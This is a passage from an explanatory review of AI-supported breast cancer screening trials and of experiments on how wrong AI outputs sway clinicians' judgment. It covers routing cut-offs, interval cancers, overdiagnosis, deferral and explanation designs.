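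Most of the extra reviews were short. Readers found three cancers in the 848 reviews that took 30 seconds or less, and four in the 130 that took more than a minute. In just over half of the cases they dismissed, they saw no notable change from the woman's previous mammogram. The AI did not take earlier mammograms into account, and a version that did might have prevented many of these reviews.

A stricter cut-off would have sent 896 mammograms for extra review and found 10 of the 11 cancers. The looser cut-off found one more cancer but required another 449 reviews and 10 recalls. At half a minute each, the extra 449 reviews would take a panel just under four hours, which many programmes would probably consider worthwhile.

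The live arrangement increased the reading workload by 6% and recalls by 11%. De Vries and colleagues also simulated letting the AI replace the second reader whenever it agreed with the first that a woman did not need recall. Combined with the extra review, this would have cut readings by up to 31%, still detected the 11 additional cancers and left recalls almost unchanged. The saving falls to 19% if three people take part in every extra review. The simulation also assumes that the first reader would work just as carefully knowing that no other person might read the case.

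The AI could not read 1,260 mammograms that fell outside its intended use, and a software time-out kept another 4,992 from reaching it. Two readers still checked these mammograms because ordinary screening continued. A programme that had given up its second readers would need a way to staff such cases at short notice.

### Tags and warnings in Germany

PRAIM tested the two-cut-off design in ordinary German screening at 12 sites from 2021 to 2023. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 260,739 women in the AI group and 201,079 in the control group. Some of the researchers worked for the software's manufacturer, Vara. The developers had used older German mammograms to set the cut-offs so that the software would tag about 60% of examinations as normal and have a warning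 ready for 1.5%.

The radiologist could see the normal tag in the worklist before opening the images. When the AI scored a mammogram as suspicious, the warning appeared only after the radiologist had judged the mammogram clear. It marked the area in question and prompted a second look. The radiologist could accept or reject the warning.

| Stage | Mammograms in the AI group |
|---|---|
| Score above the warning cut-off | 3,959 |
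| Warning shown, because the radiologist had seen nothing suspicious | 2,233 |
| Warning accepted | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled | 541 |
| Cancer diagnosed | 204 |

In PRAIM, radiologists accepted 48% of the warnings they saw, and one warning in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. In GEMINI, it took 122 extra reviews to find each cancer. Much of the difference probably comes from the cut-off, since GEMINI's AI sent a far larger share of mammograms for extra review. GEMINI's extra reviews also came after two people had cleared the mammogram, while a PRAIM warning could appear after only one had.

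Eisemann and colleagues say that the 204 cancers would otherwise have gone undetected. That may be slightly too strong, because the other radiologist could have spotted some of them independently. Still, 204 cancers are 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, which is close to the study's overall estimate of one additional cancer per 1,000. It will take two to three years of follow-up to learn how many of the 1,156 rejected warnings were also correct.

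Radiologists also found 20 cancers among the 154,891 mammograms tagged normal in the AI group, compared with 25 among the 107,164 that the software had classed as normal in the control group. At the control group's rate, they would have found about 36 in the AI group. The tag may have made radiologists less watchful, although they recalled slightly more of these women than radiologists in the control group did, which counts against that explanation. With so few cancers, the gap is also at the edge of what chance could produce.

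The median reading time was 16 seconds for mammograms tagged normal, 30 seconds for those with neither a tag nor a warning, and 99 seconds for those above the warning cut-off. The software recorded times only in the AI group. Mammograms tagged normal are mostly easy ones, which radiologists would read quickly anyway, so these figures don't show how much time the tag saved.

### How German radiologists chose their cases

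The main weakness of PRAIM is that radiologists determined which group each examination fell into by choosing whether to use the AI viewer, and some chose after seeing the tag. These radiologists read the normal-tagged mammograms in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest. They had practical reasons to switch, since for much of the study the AI viewer could not enlarge all four images together, and marks made in one program did not display properly in the other when colleagues met to discuss a case.

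As a result, the AI group had an easier caseload, with 59% of mammograms tagged normal compared with 53% in the control group. Eisemann and colleagues learned of this during data collection and changed their analysis. The new method gives most weight to mammograms that were about equally likely to end up in either group, judging by the tag and the pair of readers.

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
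|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected, before adjustment | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers detected, after adjustment | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, before adjustment | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, after adjustment | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjustment more than doubles the gain in cancer detection and turns a clear rise in recalls into a slight fall. The AI group's easier caseload can't explain the change in recalls, because easier cases would have lowered the group's raw recall rate. Presumably, teams that recall more women also used the AI viewer more often.

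The method accounts for stable differences between teams of readers, but not for a radiologist who notices something odd and then switches programs. When a placebo replaced the AI as a check, the adjusted groups differed by only 0.8%, though the uncertainty was about 10 percentage points either way. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* that the non-randomised studies are larger and report better results than the randomised ones, and they consider confounding the most likely reason. That seems a fair reason to trust the direction of PRAIM's result more than its size.

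Eisemann and colleagues also modelled what would have happened if nobody had read the normal-tagged mammograms. Readings would have fallen by 57% and recalls by 15%, while cancer detection would still have been 16.7% above the control group, compared with 17.6% in the actual study. Recalls would have fallen so much because radiologists recalled 1,905 women with normal tags in the AI group to find the 20 cancers, or about 94 false recalls for each cancer. Fan and colleagues estimated that European programmes treat a missed cancer as 111 times as bad as a false recall. By that standard, leaving these mammograms unread does slightly more harm than good, unless the comparison also counts the roughly 15,500 readings saved for each cancer missed.

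### One reader or two in Sweden

MASAI, which ran from April 2021 to December 2022, is the only one of the four studies that assigned women at random. The software, Transpara, gave each mammogram in the AI group a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists also saw the AI's findings, so the trial can't separate the effect of the routing rule from that of the detection support.

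The AI group needed 44% fewer readings than the control group, which implies that close to nine in ten mammograms had a single reader. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that radiologists still detected more cancers in the AI group, at 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0 in the control group. These results did not show whether the single reader was missing dangerous cancers that would surface later.

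*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

The trial was designed to show non-inferiority, which means ruling out a harm larger than a stated margin, in this case a 20% rise in interval cancers. AI-supported reading narrowly passed, with the top of the confidence interval at 1.18, below the limit of 1.20. The result makes a rise of 20% or more unlikely, but it does not show that interval cancers fell, because the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) presented the result as a 12% reduction, while an expert panel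 in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* more accurately called that reduction non-significant.

An 18% rise would mean about one additional interval cancer for every 3,200 women screened. A programme short of radiologists might accept that risk in return for 44% fewer readings, especially as the best single estimate is a small fall in interval cancers. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer that had grown beyond two centimetres (38 against 48). These counts are encouraging but small, and the researchers present them only as descriptive results.

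Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, a statistically significant difference. The trial counted interval cancers as missed by screening, so sensitivity in the AI group was 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. With the control group's rate of interval cancers, it would still have been 78%. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from finding more cancers at screening, and the rest from having fewer interval cancers. Sensitivity would also rise if some of the additional cancers found would never have caused harm.

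The AI score is better at recognising cancers that radiologists find than those they miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* applied the version used in MASAI to Norwegian mammograms. That version gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of cancers found at screening but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. A newer version gave that score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening and 44.5% of interval cancers. With either version, MASAI's rule would have assigned only one reader to more than half of the interval cancers.

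Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, told Science Media Centre Spain that the trial covered one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and that its readers were moderately to highly experienced. The readers' experience may matter most for a rule that relies on a single reader, since a newly qualified radiologist could miss more.

### Low scores without a reader in Spain

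The Córdoba trial's AI strategy went further. No radiologist reads a mammogram that scores below 8, and two radiologists read the rest with the AI's help, according to the trial registration on BiotechHunter's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs*. Two radiologists also read every mammogram in the usual way, without AI, so the researchers could compare both strategies on the same women.

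Allegretto reported in March 2026, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, that the AI strategy cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6%. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, and recalls rose from 4.8% to 5.5%. Across 31,301 women, that is about 31 more cancers and 220 more recalls, or seven more recalls for each additional cancer. The share of recalls that led to a cancer diagnosis stayed at about 13%.

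The trial's original hypothesis, recorded in Veeva's *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening programs in Cordoba*, was that the AI strategy could halve the workload without worsening detection or recall rates. The workload fell by more than half and detection improved, but recalls rose by about 15%. A programme might accept that increase for the extra cancers found.

Cancer detection increased only among women who had standard two-dimensional mammograms, by 1.6 per 1,000, and their recall rate rose by 1.3 percentage points. Among women who had tomosynthesis, which combines several X-rays into a layered image, detection and recalls stayed stable while workload fell by 65.5%.

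MASAI and the Córdoba trial used the same version of Transpara, so the difference in their savings (44% and 64%, respectively) comes mainly from the routing rule, not the software. Ciurescu and colleagues declined to average savings across studies because the saving depends on where the cut-off is set. They also found no consistent effect on recalls, which fell by about 20% in a Danish programme and barely changed in MASAI. They attribute such differences to the cut-off and to how programmes settle disagreements between radiologists and AI.

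In an earlier simulation, *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*, leaving mammograms with AI scores up to 5 unread reduced readings by 47% but missed 7% of the cancers, while leaving only scores up to 2 unread reduced readings by 17% and missed 1%. The Córdoba trial left scores up to 7 unread and still found more cancers overall, because radiologists using AI found more among the remaining mammograms. The net gain was one cancer per 1,000 women, but some women with low scores may have had cancers that only the ordinary readers would have found.

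### Cancers in mammograms that nobody reads

No mammogram in these four studies went entirely unread. In Córdoba, the ordinary readers could still recall a woman whom the AI strategy had ruled out. The studies therefore provide good evidence about cancers that radiologists would catch in mammograms the AI strategy would leave unread, but much less about cancers that both radiologists and the AI would miss.

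Following the Córdoba women for interval cancers will help, but the results will need careful interpretation. If an ordinary reader found cancer in a woman with a low score, she was treated and could not become an interval case. The researchers would have to add such women back to estimate what would have happened if nobody had read their scans. There will also be few interval cancers. At the rate in MASAI's control group, 31,301 women would have about 55, and a 20% rise would add only 11, which chance could easily hide. MASAI had more than three times as many women and only narrowly ruled out a rise of that size.

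Larger trials have begun. England launched one in November 2026 that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Ciurescu and colleagues list randomised trials under way in Norway, with 150,000 women, and in the United States, with 400,000. Trials of this size should give much more precise estimates of interval cancer rates, but they can settle whether it is safe to leave mammograms unread by humans only if some of them do so.

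An AI score can also direct women to a more sensitive test. In the Swedish ScreenTrustMRI trial, software picked out the 6.9% of women at highest risk among those with clear mammograms, and some of them had an MRI scan. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that their rate of "early detection failure" was less than a fifth of the rate among high-risk women who did not have the scan. This approach could find some of the cancers that are not visible on a mammogram, as most of those in the Swiss study were not. It uses scanner time, so a programme might have to offset that with the readings it saves elsewhere.

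### Overdiagnosis

Overdiagnosis means finding a cancer that would never have caused symptoms or death. The woman may have surgery or radiotherapy that can't help her, and in the statistics she counts as a success. Doctors can't tell which women were overdiagnosed, because they treat nearly everyone they diagnose.

The concern is greatest for ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Some cases become invasive and others never do. In PRAIM, DCIS detection rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, accounting for more than half of the additional cancers found. Detection of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, which could be due to chance. The warnings look somewhat better, since 142 of the 204 cancers found because of them were invasive.

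The European expert panel considers the additional cancers found in MASAI a benefit, because most were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That makes the result more reassuring than PRAIM's, but a small invasive cancer can grow too slowly to harm a woman in her lifetime. In MASAI, the AI group had 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening and only 0.2 fewer in the following two years. Without AI, the other 1.2 might have been found at the next screen, years later or never.

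Later screening rounds could help distinguish these possibilities. If AI mostly finds cancers early, women in the AI group should have fewer cancers at later screens, and the two groups' totals should draw closer. If the gap persists for many years, overdiagnosis becomes the more likely explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that none of MASAI's three published analyses included overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer as an endpoint.

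### Other programmes and other specialties

Even breast screening programmes can't simply copy each other's cut-offs. Ciurescu and colleagues describe a UK region where the vendor's recommended setting would have recalled 48.3% of women. Local adjustment brought this down to 13.0%, but the rate roughly tripled after a software upgrade to the mammography machines. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that 12 UK sites running Google's system in the background also found a shift in the data that required a new cut-off.

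The breast studies are informative because they had a second reading to remove. In other specialties, often only one doctor reads each scan, so any reduction in workload has to come from the only human check. *Impact of lung cancer screening on the workload of radiology professionals* found no earlier studies of how AI changes workload in lung screening. In its own small survey, half the respondents saw no change and about a third reported a reduction.

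In randomised trials of colonoscopy, the AI points out possible growths during the procedure but does not decide which patients a doctor examines. In one trial of 685 patients, doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients with AI and 40.4% without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the trial did not measure whether fewer people later developed cancer.

Eye screening has gone furthest in removing the human reader. *Augmentation or erosion?* also describes a system that detects retinal damage without a specialist checking the images. In a trial of 900 people with diabetes, its sensitivity was 87.2%, so it missed about one in eight of those with retinal damage. In *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases*, AI triage of 6,904 images cut the number that ophthalmologists needed to review for diabetic eye disease by about 92%. That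 study compared each reader with the agreement of two others, so it could not reveal disease that all of them missed.

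## How a wrong AI output changes a clinician's judgment

The screening trials count the cancers that radiologists and AI find together. That total can be high even if radiologists missed some cancers because of the AI that they would have found alone. To measure how often an AI error leads to a clinician's error, researchers show clinicians outputs that the researchers know are wrong and record the clinicians' decisions. They use archived images and written cases because planting errors in real care would endanger patients.

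### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with help from a supposed AI system. For each mammogram, the system suggested a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for grading how suspicious a mammogram looks. The researchers had in fact chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

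| Radiologists | Rated correctly after a right suggestion | Rated correctly after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists rejected about a fifth of the correct suggestions, so they did not simply copy the AI. But when the suggestions were wrong, an inexperienced radiologist typically got two or three of the 12 mammograms right, and a very experienced one got five or six. When the suggested category was too high, very experienced radiologists were clearly less biased, scoring 1.2 on the study's measure of bias compared with 4.0 for inexperienced radiologists.

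These figures don't directly measure missed cancers. A rating counts as wrong even if it is one category off and would lead to the same care, as when a radiologist records a harmless finding instead of no finding. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that nothing was at stake for the patients and that 12 errors in 40 is far more than a system in clinical use would make.

A lower error rate would give radiologists fewer chances to be misled. It could also make each error harder to catch, because someone who has just seen 200 correct suggestions has little reason to doubt the next one. The experiment shows that radiologists of every level can be swayed, but not how often this happens in routine work.

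### Cancers that the AI left unmarked

Dratsch and colleagues gave their readers an AI suggestion for every case, whereas in ordinary use an AI system that misses a cancer usually shows nothing.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2026 eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it.

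AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers fixed their gaze less often and for less time on these cases. Part of the loss therefore seems to come from searching less. Better judgment about suspicious areas would not help a reader who never looked at them.

This study had only ten readers, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors. But unlike in the sham-AI experiment, the same people also read the mammograms without AI. Their 71% is therefore a true baseline, whereas the 80% in the table above includes any help from correct suggestions.

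In MASAI, the radiologists also saw the AI's findings, and the rate of interval cancers did not rise. If the radiologists overlooked some cancers that the AI had not marked, they apparently made up for it by finding others that the AI had marked.

### Planted errors in written advice

Clinicians can usually choose whether to consult a language model. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested whether physicians who had that choice, and training in AI, would still be misled. The 44 participants, all physicians registered in Pakistan, had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

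The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual resources. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered, while for the other half the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six. Three physicians who did not know which group each participant was in then graded everyone's reasoning.

| | Unaltered recommendations | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference |
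|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Right diagnosis ranked first | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

The 14-point gap has an uncertainty range of 8.3 to 19.7 points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the gap on those cases was about 28 points. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger still.

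The result shows that 20 hours of training is not enough protection by itself. It does not show whether the course helped, because everyone in the trial had taken it. Untrained physicians might have done even worse.

Another experiment resembles a kind of review that many clinicians already do. More than 100 health systems use generative AI to help with patients' messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The AI drafts a reply, and a physician is supposed to check it before it goes out. In a 2025 simulation, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained serious errors:

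- One draft had a typing error in the name of a medicine.
- One gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination.
- One failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One treated a child's illness as a stomach bug, although the symptoms pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. On average, they missed the errors in two-thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13 physicians missed each error, including 15 who missed the one in a reply about a child, and only one physician corrected all four. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

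Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least one in five must have edited the draft but left the error in. A hospital that measures review quality by how often physicians edit drafts would count those edits as evidence of careful review.

Biro and colleagues had no comparison group of physicians writing replies from scratch, so some of the misses may have had little to do with AI. A tired physician could mistake ketoacidosis for a stomach bug without an AI draft. That doesn't explain the misspelled medicine, which was in the draft before the physician saw it.

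The result also affects where a hospital should set its cut-off for review. If reviewers catch only a third of errors, the cut-off should be three times as high as it would be with perfect reviewers. A fixed rule might work better for the most dangerous messages. For example, a message about a vomiting child could go straight to a nurse who phones the parent, with no draft for a busy physician to approve.

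*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* checked whether physicians in real consultations copied a chatbot's assessment into their notes. A classifier could barely distinguish their notes from those of physicians without the chatbot, and history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the comparison looked at notes as a whole, and a few wrong assessments could harm a few patients while hardly changing the average.

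### Whether any wrong advice would do the same

The result that Qazi and colleagues call automation bias may be the effect of wrong information from any source. A physician who receives a false laboratory result or a mistaken opinion from a specialist will also make worse decisions.

An experiment could separate the effect of wrong advice from the added effect of believing it came from an AI by giving three groups of physicians the same cases. One group would get no advice, another would get a wrong diagnosis labelled as a colleague's opinion, and the last would get the same wrong diagnosis labelled as an AI's. Suppose the groups were 75%, 65% and 60% accurate. Wrong advice from any source would then account for 10 points of the 15-point drop, and the AI label would account for the other five.

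The control group in the Pakistan trial received correct AI advice, so the 14 points combine the harm from wrong advice with the loss of help from correct advice. That help may be modest. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians scored 76% on written cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it. If correct advice helped as little in Pakistan, most of the 14 points came from the harm of wrong advice, but the two trials had different physicians, cases and models.

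In a 2021 experiment, Gaube and colleagues gave physicians the same incorrect advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the advice reduced diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. This suggests that the harm comes from wrong advice in general, at least when a physician reads the advice and accepts it. The experiment doesn't show what happens when a system leaves a cancer unmarked, because the physicians always had advice to consider.

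Whether physicians overtrust AI in particular or any plausible advice makes no difference to a patient who gets the wrong treatment, but it matters more for choosing a remedy. If they overtrust any plausible advice, teaching them about AI's weaknesses may help less than giving them a quick way to check the advice. An AI system can also repeat the same mistake in every hospital that uses it, which a mistaken colleague can't do.

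### Hiding doubtful outputs

A more direct remedy is to hide outputs that are likely to be wrong. Jabbour and colleagues tested this on 259 clinicians from nine American states, nearly all of whom practised hospital medicine. The cases came from real patients with acute respiratory failure, which is commonly caused by pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). A patient may have more than one of these conditions, or none. Each is treated differently, so the clinician has to decide separately about antibiotics, diuretics and steroids.

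Each clinician worked through three cases without AI and then six with it. The AI scored each possible cause from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned each clinician to a system that showed all the scores or one that hid some of them and displayed a message that the model "defers to you". The table covers only decisions where the deferring system would hide the AI's prediction.

| | No AI | Mostly wrong predictions shown | Predictions hidden |
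|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Wrong predictions made clinicians' decisions worse than when they worked alone. Deferral, which hid those predictions, brought unneeded treatments back to their level without AI. It did not reduce missed treatments, which stayed 11 points above the level without AI. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may be the more harmful mistake in these patients, in which case deferral corrected only the less serious error.

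The remaining gap in overall accuracy, 55% against 62%, could be due to chance. The rise in missed treatments was statistically significant.

One possible explanation is that clinicians took a deferral to mean that the AI had found nothing. Before the first case with AI, everyone in the deferral group had to confirm that a hidden prediction could be positive or negative, but they may not have kept this in mind while treating a patient. Another is that the visible scores drew attention away from the diagnoses whose scores were hidden. A clinician who sees a high score for heart failure and no score for pneumonia might order only diuretics.

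Tiredness or haste, rather than the AI, could explain the increase in missed treatments, because every clinician did the cases without AI first. Missed treatments were almost equally common in the two AI groups, as they would be if tiredness were the cause. The finding on unneeded treatments is more secure because it compares randomly assigned groups at the same stage of the survey.

The effect varied between clinicians. Compared with no AI, deferral raised missed treatments by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool in practice, but by only 2 points among the 78 who had. Those 78 may have learned from experience what a deferral means, but they were also older and included more physicians. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants lost 18 points of accuracy when they saw wrong predictions and regained 13 when the AI deferred, while physicians lost 10 and regained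 only 2. Jabbour and colleagues did not have enough participants to test these differences formally.

A real system would probably produce worse results, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide, and a hospital doesn't have those in advance. They hid 28 of the 135 predictions, and included some correct ones (about 11% of those hidden) to imitate an imperfect system. A system that relies on its own confidence would leave some wrong predictions visible and would probably hide more of the correct ones.

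However, the table leaves out the 107 predictions that both groups could see, which were right 91% of the time. If those predictions helped clinicians enough, an AI that sometimes defers could still be better than no AI.

Deferral might also work better in another form. In an earlier experiment by Bondi and colleagues on a wildlife conservation task, participants saw either all of the AI's predictions or none. Deferral did reduce the harm from inaccurate AI in that experiment. A hospital could likewise hide all three scores whenever one is doubtful. It could also replace the neutral message with an instruction, such as "assess for pneumonia". Either change would be easy to test with the same cases.

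### Accuracy ratings and traffic lights

A system can also show the clinician a doubtful output with a warning. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this with 72 AI-trained physicians in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The set-up resembled their first trial. The physicians were given six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, which contained deliberate errors for three of the cases.

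This time both groups received the flawed recommendations, but one group also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, meant to give physicians a realistic idea of how far to trust it. The second was a rating of the recommendation for the case in front of them, averaged across three language models from different families and shown as a number and as a red, amber or green light.

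Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (range of uncertainty 1.4 to 13.9). The benefit is probably real, but it could be too small to matter much or nearly as large as the loss in the first trial. The group received both cues together, so the trial can't show whether the benchmark figure contributed.

The 7.6-point gain is also an average over cases with correct and incorrect advice. The score rises when a red light leads a physician to reject an error or a green light leads one to accept a correct diagnosis. If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, it averaged about 15 points on those cases.

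The traffic light is only as reliable as the three models behind it. Other models may easily spot an error that a researcher inserts into ChatGPT's answer, because none of them would have made it, but errors that arise naturally can be harder to detect because models often share weaknesses. In the Stanford study of brain scans, five models all agreed with the main AI on 138 scans that it had got wrong. A green light on such a case would give the physician another reason to accept the error.

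### Written explanations

Many developers hope that an explanation will let clinicians judge whether an output is right. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested four versions of a system that diagnoses skin conditions from photographs in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. The simplest gave a diagnosis and a confidence score. The others added a heat map of the areas that influenced the AI, a set of similar images, or a written explanation from a language model. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

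In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training each looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed a harmless mole or a melanoma. The AI classified ten of the 12 correctly. The table shows how many percentage points the participants' accuracy rose or fell with AI help.

| Version | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
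| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The written explanation had the largest effect, making clinicians more likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. It helped on balance only because the AI was usually right. If these effects held at other levels of AI accuracy, written explanations would produce more correct answers than the plain version as long as the AI was right at least 58% of the time. But that calculation treats a missed melanoma and a false alarm as equally bad, which few patients would accept.

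The way the system produced its explanations helps account for this. One model made the diagnosis from the photograph, and a separate language model then wrote a justification for it. When the diagnosis was wrong, the language model still cited features that supported it. In one case, the AI mistook a harmless but unusual mole for a melanoma, and the explanation cited the mismatch between the mole's two halves. The description was fair, but the mismatch was a poor reason to diagnose cancer.

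In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had to name the condition themselves instead of choosing between two answers. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. With AI, that rate was 21.5 percentage points higher. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed, whichever explanation they saw, and Xu and colleagues describe the physicians as resilient.

That conclusion may be too generous. Physicians who start at 11.5% accuracy can't drop much lower. One who would have wrongly guessed eczema but instead accepts the AI's wrong answer of psoriasis has followed a bad suggestion, yet scores zero either way. The radiologists in the sham-AI experiment were working in their own specialty, so their accuracy could drop much further.

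There is better evidence that expertise helps. In the same task, 320 medical students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. Xu and colleagues counted participants as deferential if they were correct only on images where the AI was also correct. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians, with an uncertainty range from almost zero to 13 points.

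Adding a written explanation to the AI's diagnosis and confidence did not further improve the physicians' accuracy. Their accuracy rose 17.7 points with the explanation and 25.8 points without it, a difference that could be due to chance. However, the physicians' own confidence matched their accuracy more closely when they had the explanation. This could be useful in a clinic, where a physician who is rightly unsure can ask a dermatologist.

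By contrast, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a study of written radiology cases, concluded that explaining the reasoning behind a diagnosis helped physicians find and correct the model's errors. The two results are compatible if an explanation helps mainly when the reader can check it. A radiologist who reads that a scan shows fluid in the left lung can look for it there, but someone without training who reads that a mole has an irregular border may see irregularity in any border.

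### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's diagnosis. Half made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, while the other half saw the AI's from the start. The second group then reconsidered each case with the AI's answer hidden, so both groups made two decisions per image.

Among physicians who saw a written explanation, the share counted as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI gave its answer first. Columbia DBMI concludes that doctors' ability to catch AI errors depends on thinking for themselves first. The evidence for this is limited because the researchers divided 153 physicians among eight combinations of explanation and order. Each group had about 19 people, so a 19-point difference amounts to three or four of them.

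The measure is also crude, because each physician saw only two or three images on which the AI was wrong. Even without AI, a physician who is right 11.5% of the time would misread both of two such images 78% of the time. Many of the physicians counted as deferential may not have known the answer.

The order made no clear difference to final accuracy. The physicians' results differed by two percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Deciding first is still a sensible precaution for a judgment that takes seconds. Screening programmes can build it into the software, as PRAIM did by showing its warning only after the radiologist had judged a mammogram clear. The eye-tracking results support this precaution more strongly than the skin experiment does. If a reader searches the whole image before seeing the AI's marks, the areas it leaves unmarked can't make that search less careful,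 though knowing that a second check is coming might.

Deciding before seeing the AI's output takes time, and for some tasks it would remove the reason for using AI. A physician who has already written a reply, for example, no longer needs the AI's draft. The physician could instead note only the most serious possible cause of the symptoms before seeing the draft, but the message simulation did not test this.

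People can also become attached to their first answer. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 alone scored 92%, while physicians using it scored 76%. One explanation, which the researchers suggested but did not test, is that physicians dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. A rule that makes physicians commit to an answer early could strengthen this habit. Whether the rule is worthwhile depends on whether the physician or the AI is more often right when they disagree, which a hospital can check in its own past cases.

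Finally, the precaution works only if clinicians can still judge well without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy. In procedures done without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the introduction and 22.4% in the three months after. Differences between the patients or the seasons could explain some of the drop. The review suggests that departments using AI should regularly measure how well their staff perform without it, although nobody yet knows how often.

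## What happens when reviewers face many flags

Clinicians learn to dismiss flags after seeing many false ones and to accept them after seeing many correct ones. Making a system more accurate therefore eases alert fatigue but can worsen automation bias.

Psychologists call part of this probability matching, which means that people respond to a signal about as often as it has been right before. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) suggests that this may explain how clinicians treat alerts. If 14% of a system's flags are right, as in the worked example of 10,000 patients, and a clinician acts on a random 14% of them, the clinician would treat about 22 of the 160 flagged patients who are ill. Real clinicians should do better than random choice, but only if they examine the patient before deciding whether to dismiss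 the flag.

### Why rare errors are harder to find

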